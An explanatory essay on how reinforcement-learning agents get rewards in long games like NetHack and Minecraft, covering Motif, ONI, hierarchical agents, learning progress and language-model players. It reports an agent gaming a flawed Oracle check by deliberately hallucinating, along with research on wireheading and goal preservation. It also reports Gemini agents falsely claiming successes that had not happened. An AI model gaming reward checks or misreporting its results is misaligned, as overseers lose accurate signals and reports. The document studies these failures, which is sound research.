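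ELE earned rewards on the four early-game tasks where the competing methods earned none. It took 547 steps on average to find the Oracle. An intermediate human player found the Oracle in 48% of 170 games, taking 899 steps on average when successful. Three of the competing methods learned from the same recordings, so access to expert play alone can't explain ELE's advantage. The closest competitor rewarded the agent for screen changes that expert play would likely produce. Such changes are hard to predict when the next room or level is random. Across all tasks, a randomly chosen ELE run beat a run of that method about 70% of the time.

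The agents played more recklessly than people do, and the reward probably encourages this. If an agent rushes through in 10 steps what takes a careful expert 40, it gets the reward for 40 steps. The tasks lasted only a few hundred steps on average, so the agents could do well without the caution that a full game requires.

### Motif's three stages

Motif, the method of Klissarov and colleagues, draws on the knowledge of the language model Llama 2 by having it compare two events from the game. This is easier than playing the game, and Llama 2 made no progress when it chose the actions itself.

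In the first stage, the language model compares events. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected about 10 million observations from agents trained on the game's score and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2 to describe NetHack and the game's goal, analyse the two messages, and choose the better one or neither.

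The choices were mostly sensible, but the reasoning behind them was sometimes poor. In one example, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to one about solid stone, on the grounds that the hero might be able to descend, but the staircase led up.

In the second stage, a much smaller network learns to give each message a score, r, that reproduces these choices. The scores for messages a and b determine the probability that the language model prefers a:

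P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a has a score of 1 and b a score of 0, the probability that a is preferred is about 73%. Training the small network adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, and an answer of "neither" pulls the two scores together. The network can then score messages quickly while the agent trains, when asking the language model about every step would be far too slow.

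In the third stage, an agent learns by reinforcement learning. When it sees message m, its reward is

r(m) / N³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is the median score. The researchers first rescale the scores to have an average of zero. They can also add the task reward, with a weight for each.

The threshold removes the lower half of the scores to reduce noise from the language model's mistakes. It also removes penalties for bad events such as kicking the hero's own kitten, even though messages about this were among the lowest-scoring.

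Dividing by N³ prevents the agent from farming reward by repeating a message. The agent gets an eighth of the original reward the second time it sees a message and a thousandth the tenth time. Since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … is about 1.2, repeating a message forever earns the agent only about 20% more than seeing it once. Without the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops trying to use armour and weapons, which its limited set of actions didn't allow.

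### Outscoring an agent trained on score

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The score-trained agent descended too fast. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer. The agent trained on both rewards died sooner than the Motif-only agent, but it went deeper and fought better.

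The agent trained on Motif's reward also killed its pet less often than the agent trained on the game score. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of games, because this earned points and stopped the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. The Motif-trained agent killed its pet in about 33% of games, though this figure varied widely between training runs.

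Klissarov and colleagues attribute the results partly to rewards for events that tend to come before progress. Opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but Motif rewards it because something useful may be behind the door. The reward therefore resembles a value function, but it is not a potential function, because it is never subtracted later.

Agents that received the same reward for every message weren't competitive with Motif's, so the language model's choices mattered. The quality of the recorded games mattered less. Motif did almost as well without messages from games that scored above 700, but it failed when the limit was 400, which left only a few tens of thousands of pairs.

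Motif also made progress on reaching dungeon levels 3 and 4, where random network distillation had failed. These levels are close to the start of the game, so the experiments show that Motif helps an agent survive and explore early on. They don't test whether its reward would lead an agent to win.

### The Oracle exploit

The most surprising result came from a task in which the agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, several levels below the start. Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with Motif's. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, but when they watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

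1. Stay alive on the first level for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
3. Wait for another monster to come close, and avoid attacking it even if it attacks the hero.
4. Survive until the hallucination makes that monster look like the Oracle.

In the post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, Pierluca D'Oro, who co-led the study, explains why this worked. The software checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was on a square next to the hero. Hallucination changes the symbols on the screen, so the software counted a monster shown with that symbol as the Oracle. D'Oro calls this wireheading, a term for an agent interfering with the signal that determines its reward.

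The last step is less unlikely than it may seem, because the hero can wait for many turns. If the hallucination lasts 200 turns and the monster takes on one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the monster would appear as the Oracle at least once in about 39% of cases.

The original preprint reports a success rate of 30%, averaged over ten training runs. Dharna and colleagues recount the case in their 2026 collection but give a rate of 40%. They don't explain the higher figure, which may come from a later version of the experiment or a different selection of runs.

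The outcome depended on both the reward and the wording of the prompt:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Oracle reward only | The agent never found the Oracle and learned nothing useful |
| Motif's reward only | The agent played cautiously and never found the Oracle |
| Both rewards | About 30% success, through hallucination |
| Both rewards, with a reworded prompt | The agent learned to go down the dungeon to find the Oracle |
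| Both rewards, with success counted only when the hero isn't hallucinating | The agent still succeeded, but less often |

The reworded prompt had almost the same meaning as the original. It called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the language model to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. These changes altered some of the preferences, and therefore the reward, enough that the agent learned a different strategy. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task, so a designer could test a prompt on one task and miss a problem it causes on another.

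Klissarov and colleagues call the exploit "misalignment by composition" because two rewards that seemed harmless separately produced unwanted behaviour together. But the Oracle reward had the flaw from the start. An agent trained on it alone learned nothing, so it never exploited the flaw. With Motif's reward added, the agent learned to survive and fight well enough to do so. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that a lack of known exploits may only mean that earlier agents were too weak to find them.

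The result with the loophole closed is better evidence for Motif than the original 30%, because an agent that succeeds without hallucinating has to go down and find the real Oracle. No agent had done that to any meaningful extent without human demonstrations.

### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a collection of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected them from agents trained for a billion steps on the game's score, even for tasks that didn't use the score as a reward. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues object in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) that this relies on already having an easier reward. Their system, ONI, collects the messages while the agent learns.

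ONI sends new messages to a language model on a separate machine, and the agent keeps playing while it waits for the answers. In about 20 hours of training, the agent took two billion steps and the language model labelled around 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the answers into rewards:

| Method | Question for the language model | Reward for a new message |
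|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Is this message helpful? | None until the language model has labelled it |
| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a small network predicts that it is helpful, otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A score from a small network, as in Motif |

Classification matched Motif on the score task and on reaching levels 3 and 4, but not on the Oracle task. Ranking brought no significant gain over classification, although it can reward a rare treasure more than a few coins. Even retrieval often did nearly as well, probably because the same useful messages recur often early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse, but classification still worked because it could generalise to similar messages.

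Zheng and colleagues knew about the exploit but kept the original Oracle task, so its success rates don't show how often their agents reached the real Oracle.

The researchers also tested a much simpler reward, based on how similar the words of each message were to those of a written goal. It did about as well as Motif and ONI on several of the standard tasks, so good results on these tasks don't require a language model's full understanding. The simple method failed when the goals contained a "not". It produced nearly identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the reverse, whereas ONI's agents behaved differently.

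Learning the reward during play could matter more later in the game. Motif's small network learned from messages that weak agents had seen, which would have included almost none about the Amulet. ONI could query a language model about such messages when they first appeared, but only if the agent survived long enough to see them.

### Rewards for separate skills

Researchers can also steer an agent's behaviour by rewording Motif's prompt. Klissarov and colleagues added instructions for three styles of play and compared each agent with one whose prompt contained no hints. The agent whose prompt favoured gold collected 106% more of it, the one whose prompt favoured combat killed 150% more monsters, and the one whose prompt favoured stairs made only 17% more descents. The combat prompt also raised the reward for attacking the hero's pet, because the instruction did not exclude pets.

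*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, 2025) builds on this by giving each skill its own reward. A person describes the skills in ordinary language, and the rewards come from a language model's preferences. The language model then writes code that helps train the skills and combine them into longer behaviour. MaestroMotif did better than existing approaches on a set of complex NetHack tasks.

Separate skills could reduce the credit assignment problem. If one skill is finding the stairs and another is fighting, the agent can learn each from rewards that arrive soon after it acts. The program that combines the skills can handle their order, such as fighting nearby monsters before continuing to the stairs. But an important skill that nobody described, such as preparing for Medusa, could be missing.

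### Language models that write reward code

A language model can also write the reward as a program. Zheng and colleagues describe Eureka, a 2023 system for robot control, and Auto MC-Reward, a 2024 system for Minecraft, among several that work roughly as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and of the information available from the environment, in some cases including its source code.
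2. It writes a function that calculates a reward from that information.
3. An agent trains on this reward, and the software records statistics about how it did.
4. The language model uses the statistics to revise the function, and the process repeats.

A person can read the resulting code and look for loopholes, which is much harder with a neural network's scores. In NetHack, for example, a reviewer could check whether the hero can drop a towel and pick it up again for another reward. A designer could also ask the language model for a potential function that falls to zero at the end of the game, so that even a poorly chosen function would leave the best strategy unchanged.

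However, reward functions written as code work best with clearly labelled information, such as health or dungeon level. Zheng and colleagues note that it is unclear how such functions could make good use of images or free text. A coded reward for helpful messages might need separate rules for thousands of wordings, whereas Motif's network can generalise from examples.

Repeatedly revising the reward would also be slow in a long game. At the training speed assumed earlier, trying 20 reward functions one after another for a billion steps each would take 40 days on one processor. If none of the resulting agents ever won, the language model could compare them only by measures such as depth, survival or score. It might then revise the reward to encourage diving or camping instead of winning.

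Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, leave the reward unchanged and use a language model's advice elsewhere in training. Their method stores sub-goals and short sequences of actions that the language model suggests, along with the agent's own best attempts. It then adjusts the advantage, which is the estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's usual choice in that state:

adjusted advantage = η × advantage + ξ × utility

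The utility is high when the agent's action resembles a stored action that serves the current goal and has a high expected reward and high confidence. Early in training, an agent that has found no reward has advantages close to zero, so the utility provides a learning signal. As training continues, ξ falls to 0 and η rises to 1, leaving only the ordinary advantage.

MIRA needed less experience than standard reinforcement learning and reached returns similar to those of methods that consult a language model much more often. The advice loses influence over time, so bad advice can't permanently change what the agent is trying to maximise. But as with the fading advice in PIES, a NetHack agent might lose the guidance while still needing it.

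### Whether the objective is still hand-written

In Motif, the designer stated the objective in a sentence and used Llama 2 to produce the reward values. The reward is not hand-written in the sense that nobody decided how many points a door or a staircase should earn. But the default prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, and its examples were killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, which a person might also choose for a hand-written reward.

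This also makes it less surprising that Motif's agent outscored the agent trained on the score. The prompt already specified a high score as a goal, so Motif's contribution was a reward from which an agent could learn to score higher than it could from the score itself.

Klissarov and colleagues removed the hints to test how much they mattered, so Llama 2 had to rely on its own knowledge of what NetHack players try to do. The agent still performed well on the score task, although adding the one-sentence hint improved its results significantly. This is the strongest evidence that a language model can supply a useful objective by itself. However, the researchers still prompted Llama 2 for good play and progress in NetHack, and the messages still came from agents trained on score.

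Without the hints, the objective still came from people, though not from the designer. Llama 2 could generate the goal of retrieving the Amulet because people had written about the game. ELE's progress measure also comes from people, in this case players who were trying to win. Bruce and colleagues chose those players by their record of winning, so the researchers' idea of good play also influenced the reward.

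A reward based on the right goal can still encourage the wrong action at a given moment. Motif's small network takes only the current message as input, so going downstairs gets the same reward whether the hero is strong or about to die. The reward also stays the same after the hero has taken the Amulet, when winning requires going up. A reward that included the hero's condition and inventory could distinguish these cases, but the language model would have to compare whole situations instead of single messages.

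The method also depends on the language model's knowledge of the game. NetHack has been popular for decades, and Llama 2 could describe its rules and goal in detail. When the researchers asked another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about NetHack, it described the game as a first-person shooter. Its preferences would have been a poor basis for a reward, and even a much better model might be of little use for a new game that nobody has written about.

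## Agents that set their own sub-goals

Motif rewards events after they happen, and its agent never aims for a particular staircase or treasure. Other agents first pick a sub-goal and then try to reach it. A sub-goal is self-set if the agent, or a model working alongside it, picks it during training or play instead of following a fixed sequence that a designer wrote.

Setting a goal means deciding which goal to pursue, how to judge whether the agent has reached it, and why it is worth pursuing. The agent doesn't have to make all three decisions. For example, a NetHack agent may pick the nearest staircase as its next goal, while a programmer's code checks whether the hero is standing on it, and the staircase is worth reaching only because the designer rewards ascension. Even when the goal is sensible, an agent can pass a flawed check without reaching it, as the hallucinating agents did when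 they "found" the Oracle without leaving the first level.

### Two-level agents

A common design divides the agent into an upper policy that names sub-goals and a lower policy that tries to reach them. Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. Every K steps, the upper policy looks at the state and names a sub-goal, g.
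2. For the next K steps, the lower policy chooses the actions. It receives both the state and g as input.
3. After each action, the lower policy's reward is −‖f(s′) − g‖, the negative of the distance between the new state s′ and the sub-goal. The function f picks out the part of the state that the sub-goal refers to, such as the agent's position.
4. The upper policy's reward is the task reward collected over the K steps, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹r_K.

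If the lower policy walks straight to a staircase five squares away, its rewards are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, a total of −10. If it stands still for five steps, the total is −25. The lower policy can therefore learn from its first few steps, long before the agent wins a game.

The upper policy has far fewer decisions to evaluate. At one sub-goal every 30 steps, the interval Elashaal and colleagues used, a NetHack game of 30,000 steps contains 1,000 sub-goals. But their formula discounts by γ³⁰ per sub-goal, so a win at the end of the game loses as much weight as before. If a designer instead applied a discount factor of 0.999 once per sub-goal, the win would keep 37% of its weight, the same as with a discount factor of about 0.99997 per step.

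The lower policy can also learn from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay, a method Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. If the agent aims for one square and ends up on another, the software stores the attempt a second time as if the other square had been the goal, so the attempt also counts as a success. This works well for positions on a map, but if an agent has never held the Amulet, the software has no attempts to relabel as successes at getting it.

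When both policies train at once, the upper policy may learn that staircases are useless sub-goals, because the lower policy fails to reach most of them early on. That conclusion becomes wrong as soon as the lower policy improves. Elashaal and colleagues list such shifting conditions among the main difficulties with two-level agents.

Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) tried the design on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Their upper policy chose an object on the screen, such as a ladder or the key, and the lower policy earned a reward for reaching it. The agent learned to fetch the key and take it to a door, which standard methods of the time did not. But the researchers had given the agent a way to recognise objects, so it chose from a short list of places that were likely to matter.

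Two levels of policy make it easier for an agent to learn from a distant reward once it has found that reward. Until then, every sub-goal gives the upper policy zero reward, so it needs a signal other than the task reward to choose between them.

### Learning progress

One candidate is learning progress, which means how fast the agent is getting better at a goal. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues developed the idea in robotics research that took infants' curiosity as its model. In its simplest form, the software compares the agent's recent success rate at a goal with its success rate some time before:

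learning progress = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

Suppose a NetHack agent has three goals to practise:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reach level 3 alive | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Ascend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should practise reaching level 3, because it has almost nothing left to learn about doors and is learning nothing from its attempts to ascend. It would choose doors forever if it always picked the sub-goal with the highest success rate, and ascension if it always picked the one with the lowest.

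In practice, the software chooses goals at random, favoring those with more learning progress but giving every goal some chance, because a goal with no progress today may become learnable later. If it picks uniformly at random 20% of the time and in proportion to learning progress otherwise, it chooses doors about 12% of the time, level 3 about 82% and ascension about 7%. The formula uses the absolute value of progress so that the agent also practices goals it is getting worse at. For example, an agent that used to reach level 3 in 90% of games and now does so in only 60% has forgotten some of what it learned and should practice that goal again.

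Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues tested this in *CURIOUS* (2019) with a simulated robot arm. The arm could practise several kinds of goal, such as moving its hand to a point, pushing a cube or stacking one cube on another. The researchers added distracting goals that involved a cube out of the arm's reach. An agent that chose goals by learning progress spent less practice on these than one that chose at random, and it learned the possible goals faster. When the researchers disturbed one of its sensors, its success rate on the affected goals fell. Because the agent used the absolute value of learning progress, this drop led it to practise those goals again.

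Chance can look like progress, however. Suppose the agent succeeds at some goal half the time by luck, and the software compares the last 20 attempts with the 20 before. The two success rates will differ by about 0.13 on average, almost as much as the real improvement on level 3. This is a milder form of the noisy television problem. Comparing groups of 500 attempts reduces the average difference to about 0.025, but the software then takes much longer to detect real progress.

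Counting attempts separately for each goal also becomes impractical when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals and 40 attempts at each, the agent would need a million attempts for a first estimate. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has a language-model agent predict its own progress instead. A small network takes as input the agent's internal representation of a goal written in words, and learns to predict the probability of success. The agent estimates its learning progress as the difference between the network's current prediction and that of an older copy. Because the network generalises, practice at growing one plant also changes the estimate for growing another.

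Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in a small text world with about 25,000 goals, most of them impossible. The agent could pick things up, grow plants from water and seeds, and feed animals. When new goals replaced old ones during training, MAGELLAN was the only method they compared that let the agent master the whole range of possible goals, even though some of the other methods used goal groupings prepared by an expert. However, the dependencies in this world are only a few steps deep, far fewer than in NetHack.

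### Goals from a teacher and from language

Oudeyer, Colas and others call an agent that sets and pursues its own goals autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". CURIOUS is autotelic in a limited sense, because the researchers defined every kind of goal in advance. Colas and colleagues' *IMAGINE* (2020) goes further by inventing goals in language. A simulated companion describes what the agent has just done, and the agent learns from these descriptions to judge whether it has achieved a goal. It then recombines words from the descriptions, so an agent that knows about growing animals and picking up plants can set itself the goal of growing a plant. Some invented goals are impossible, such as growing a piece of furniture, but agents that practised invented goals explored more and did better on instructions they had never received.

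A second network can also learn to set the goals. In *Learning with AMIGo* (2020), Campero, Raileanu and colleagues trained a teacher that picks a square in a grid world and a student that earns a reward when it changes what is on that square, for instance by stepping there or picking up a key. The teacher's reward depends on how many steps the student takes. If the threshold is 10, the teacher earns a positive reward when the student succeeds after 15 steps, and a negative one when it succeeds after 4 or fails. The threshold rises as the student improves, so the teacher has to set harder goals that the student can still reach.

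Delaying to help the teacher would lower the student's own reward, because discounting makes a later success worth less. AMIGo solved mazes with locked doors and hidden keys where several novelty bonuses, including random network distillation, failed. But map coordinates describe goals poorly in NetHack, because the same square may hold a shop in one game and solid rock in the next. Mu and colleagues (2022) therefore let the teacher choose among short descriptions, including NetHack's own messages. Across 13 tasks, some of them small levels built with NetHack's engine, versions of AMIGo and NovelD that used language did 47% to 85% better than the originals.

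A goal can be the right difficulty and produce learning progress without being useful. For example, a NetHack agent could make progress by learning to drop each of several hundred different items. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to filter out such goals. Given a list of tasks the agent already does well, the model selects others that seem interesting to learn next. OMNI then chooses among those by learning progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, after adding many repetitive and impossible tasks to the useful ones. Their agent learned more of the useful tasks than one guided by learning progress alone.

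Language models can also propose all of an agent's goals. Faldor and colleagues describe Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, as writing programs and storing them in a growing library of skills. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on the player's inventory, surroundings and past successes, wrote a program to do it, and judged from the game's state whether the program had worked. Its standing instruction was to discover as many different things as possible. Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier methods.

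Voyager also tests what parts of its system contribute by removing them. When a random list of tasks replaced GPT-4's proposals, the agent found 93% fewer kinds of item, because an agent told to make an iron pickaxe before it has found any iron can only fail. Without GPT-4's judgement of whether a task had succeeded, the agent found 73% fewer, which shows that it also needs to know when to stop working on a goal.

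DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 (2025) first learned from recordings of people playing. In a new game, one Gemini model then set it tasks, another scored its attempts, and the agent trained on the results. It improved in a survival game that had not been part of its original training, without new recordings of human play. Because the second model's score is the reward, an agent that learned to exploit errors in the scoring would get more reward without playing better.

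### Language models as players

The strongest language models can now get far in a game without being trained on it. In January 2026, Kenny built an interface by hand so that models could play NetHack, but they struggled. He believed that a model would need a perfect interface to win. GPT-6 Astra won in September with an interface it had written itself, and Kenny had neither written nor read any of the code.

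The model's tools batched its key presses and left tedious work to code, and it kept its notes in files instead of one long conversation. It also had access to NetHack's source code. Ryan and colleagues describe reading the source as practically a rite of passage for the game's enthusiasts. For a program, it replaces a great deal of trial and error because it contains the exact rules for every monster and item, including ones that would normally kill an unprepared player.

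GPT-6 Astra won one of its three attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1% to 90%, so it isn't clear how reliably it could win. It also played one of the easier characters. But the win shows that a language model can finish NetHack in one life, which no agent trained on the game's score or on novelty has come close to doing.

The run in which four Gemini 4 Argon agents beat Minecraft shows in more detail how such models divide up a long task. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen dependent steps between an empty inventory and the final boss, the Ender Dragon, and they let the agents divide the work themselves. Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed roles in the game's chat. The agents soon agreed on who would gather food, look for diamonds, smelt iron and prepare a portal.

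The result resembles a two-level agent. A language model chose a sub-goal, such as mining all the iron ore within 16 blocks of a certain place, and wrote a short program to carry it out. The program returned text describing what had happened, and the model then chose the next sub-goal. The team ran 2,783 programs before it won, and half of them finished within 33.5 seconds. The lower level needed no training because the model could already write the code.

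The agents sometimes had trouble judging whether they had succeeded. One agent's program sent a message reporting a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. Another agent reported returning with twelve units of blaze powder one second after it had burned to death, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. Faldor and colleagues had instructed the agents to check the result of each action, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. In a long game, an agent that doesn't notice a false success could base the rest of its plan on it.

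The agents also failed for hours to use facts that any guide to the game contains. Ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon, so a player normally destroys them first. The team opened the way to the dragon about 13 hours in, but no agent identified the crystals as the problem until about hour 21. Destroying them became the next sub-goal and took 4 hours and 40 minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes later, having caused 69 of the players' 605 deaths. A player who dies in Minecraft loses time and equipment but can continue, whereas in NetHack the first death would have ended the game.

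A single agent can have more trouble recovering from a setback. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026) recounts a 141-hour Minecraft test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. GPT-6 Astra had stored valuable late-game items in a chest. An exploding monster called a creeper destroyed the chest and the bed that set where the player would return after dying. The model later discovered the loss and spent several hours doing nothing but farming potatoes.

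The model's behaviour has simpler explanations than the apparent sadness the article describes. Food is a reasonable first goal for a player who has to start again, and a potato farm yields a success at every harvest. Its mistake was to keep farming long after the goal had served its purpose. An agent that chose goals by learning progress would have moved on, because a success rate that stays near 100% shows no progress. By contrast, when a Gemini agent drowned with all twelve items needed to open the final portal, two agents sent a third the items' exact location and told it when they would vanish. The third agent recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. The Gemini team had the advantage of other players nearby, so the two runs don't show which model is better at recovering from setbacks.

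Vals AI recorded that GPT-6 Astra had got further in Minecraft than any earlier AI system, but that record did not last. Faldor and colleagues cite a project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon on 15 September, the day before the article appeared. That agent used 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, whereas the Gemini team had only a general programming library for controlling players. A third project also reported defeating the dragon, in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

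SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test on Slay the Spire and its sequel, measures win rates over many games, which are more informative than single runs. A few months before the test appeared, the best language models could barely win, according to Chen. They now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the hardest, their win rate is far lower, and well below that of Amber Eye, 8e9f's specially trained engine. The settings may not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that general knowledge is enough for a model to win an easy game, while practice still matters a lot in a hard one.

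These models also get more time to think than a person would. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal without a walkthrough, using a tool that paused the game whenever the model needed to work out its next moves. This advantage matters less in NetHack and Slay the Spire because they are turn-based.

### What replaced the reward

These models chose sub-goals in text, kept notes and changed their plans when something failed, so they could work towards a win they had never reached. Nobody trained them on a reward from the game while they played.

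Their knowledge came from what human players had written. A model that has read players' accounts of Medusa can decide to keep a towel it finds on level 3. Credit assignment is a much smaller problem for such a model because players have already worked out the connection between the towel and Medusa. Faldor and colleagues say that their run tests whether a model can turn what it knows about Minecraft into working programs, not whether it can play a game it has never seen.

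Before playing, the models had also learned from rewards on other tasks. Developers train current models with rewards for solving problems in programming and mathematics, among other things, and the Gemini players were the same coding agents that Google DeepMind uses for software work. Breaking a project into parts, testing each one and keeping notes are useful habits in both software and Minecraft. The agents' play therefore doesn't show that a long game needs no rewards.

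People also set the final goal in every case. The Gemini agents chose sub-goals such as building a portal or smelting iron, but they did so because people had instructed them to defeat the dragon. Whether choosing sub-goals could ever amount to choosing one's own reward is a separate question.

### Games the models have not read about

Testing a model on an unfamiliar game would help separate its ability to find good sub-goals from its memory of other people's advice. If a model did well in NetHack and badly in a new game of similar difficulty, most of its success in NetHack probably came from what it had read.

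ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's results on the semi-private games under two conditions. In the standard condition, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long.

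| Reasoning effort | Only the model's chosen notes | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The information the model kept mattered far more than the effort it spent on each move. Notes may record where an object is but leave out what the model needed it for, or which explanations it had already ruled out. An agent that loses this information has to work out its sub-goals again.

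With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took each level's median from those who completed it. The model can't have achieved these results by trying actions at random. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

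These results are strong evidence that a model can work out goals in a game nobody has explained to it, but weaker evidence about games like NetHack. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A player can then confirm a theory with one or two trials. In NetHack, a bad result may be due to chance, and the test needed to find out may kill the player's character.

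Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures whether models' scores improve as they repeatedly play a campaign board game and take notes. The designers chose an obscure game that models are unlikely to have memorised. For a test of learning, Epoch AI also wants games that models play badly at first but could plausibly get better at, because improvement is hard to measure in a model that already plays well.

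NetHack could serve as such a test if a researcher changed its rules. Suppose some other common item, instead of a towel, protected the hero from Medusa, and the model could not read the new source code. A model that depended on published advice would carry a towel to Medusa's island and die there. To win, it would have to record what killed it and look for another defence in the next game, as the first human players did.

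## Whether an agent can choose its own reward

An agent that sets its own sub-goals still relies on somebody else to decide what the sub-goals are for. It would be more independent if it could choose its reward as well. A short argument concludes that no agent can do this completely:

1. An agent that maximises reward and is free to set that reward will choose one that it can satisfy by doing nothing.
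2. To prevent this, something has to judge the possible rewards by a standard that the agent does not set.
3. That standard then does the work of a reward, because it determines what the agent learns to do.
4. An agent can therefore choose its means, such as sub-goals and intermediate rewards, but not its final standard.

Suppose a NetHack agent can give itself any reward from 0 to 1 at each step. If it always chooses 1, standing still earns as much per step as any other way of playing, so the reward contains no information about how to play.

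*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a version of the first premise. It assumes that one action always produces the maximum reward of 1, and that honest work earns at most r per step on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, taking that action forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step first is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. If γ is 0.99 and r is 0.8, the two values are 100 and 99.8, so the best policy never includes honest work. The proof would fail if honest work could also earn the maximum, because the agent would then have no reason to prefer either.

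### Three objections

The first premise assumes that the agent compares rewards by how much each would give it. An agent that can foresee the effects of a change might judge them by its present goals instead. Suppose it currently receives 1 for ascending and wins 10% of its games. If it switched to a reward for standing still, it would never win again. Its expected return under its present reward would fall from 0.1 to 0, so it would refuse the switch. But it would accept a reward for finding staircases if that raised its win rate to 15%. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, where he predicted that advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from change.

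This is a good objection to the first premise, but it supports the conclusion. The agent rejects the easy reward because of a goal it already has and did not choose. The objection also applies only to agents that predict how a new reward would change them. Most of the learning algorithms described so far make no such prediction and reinforce whatever came before a high reward.

Another objection is that the standard could be learning itself rather than any particular task. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) argues that autonomous agents should assign their own rewards to what they observe, since animals' rewards also arise inside the organism. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses a candidate for a general internal reward, based on a theory of the brain called the free energy principle. The agent receives more reward the better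 it minimises surprise.

A NetHack agent could minimise surprise by staying in an empty room. If it expects to eat when hungry, the room would eventually surprise it, but that expectation then acts as a reward, and something other than the agent supplied it. A prediction-error bonus does the opposite and rewards the agent for being surprised. Someone has to choose between these two objectives or pick a third, such as learning progress, and none of them gives winning priority over other things the agent could learn.

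A reward can be internal to an agent without the agent having chosen it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. But evolution determined which events would produce them.

A third objection comes from evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, but a young animal that plays or explores is not trying to have more offspring. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents inherit reward functions from their parents and use them to learn during their lives. No central program ranks the rewards. Whether an agent dies or has children depends on its age and energy, so rewards that help a population grow should become more common.

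The animals did not choose their rewards, so this doesn't refute the conclusion either, but it shows that the third premise is too simple. The standard for selecting a reward need not be anyone's goal, including the agent's. An agent may even act against that standard if its surroundings change. For example, a taste for sugar once helped people survive but can now make them ill.

### The best reward for a limited agent

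Singh and colleagues turned the comparison with evolution into a mathematical problem, which later work calls the optimal reward problem. It has two levels:

- Inner level: an agent learns from reward r, and h(r) is the history of everything that happens to it while it learns.
- Outer level: r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h(r))

Here F is the measure that matters in the end, such as the number of offspring or wins, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. Singh and colleagues showed that an agent can achieve a higher average F when it is rewarded for something other than F itself.

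They put a simulated animal in a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry, and water added nothing. But the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

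| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
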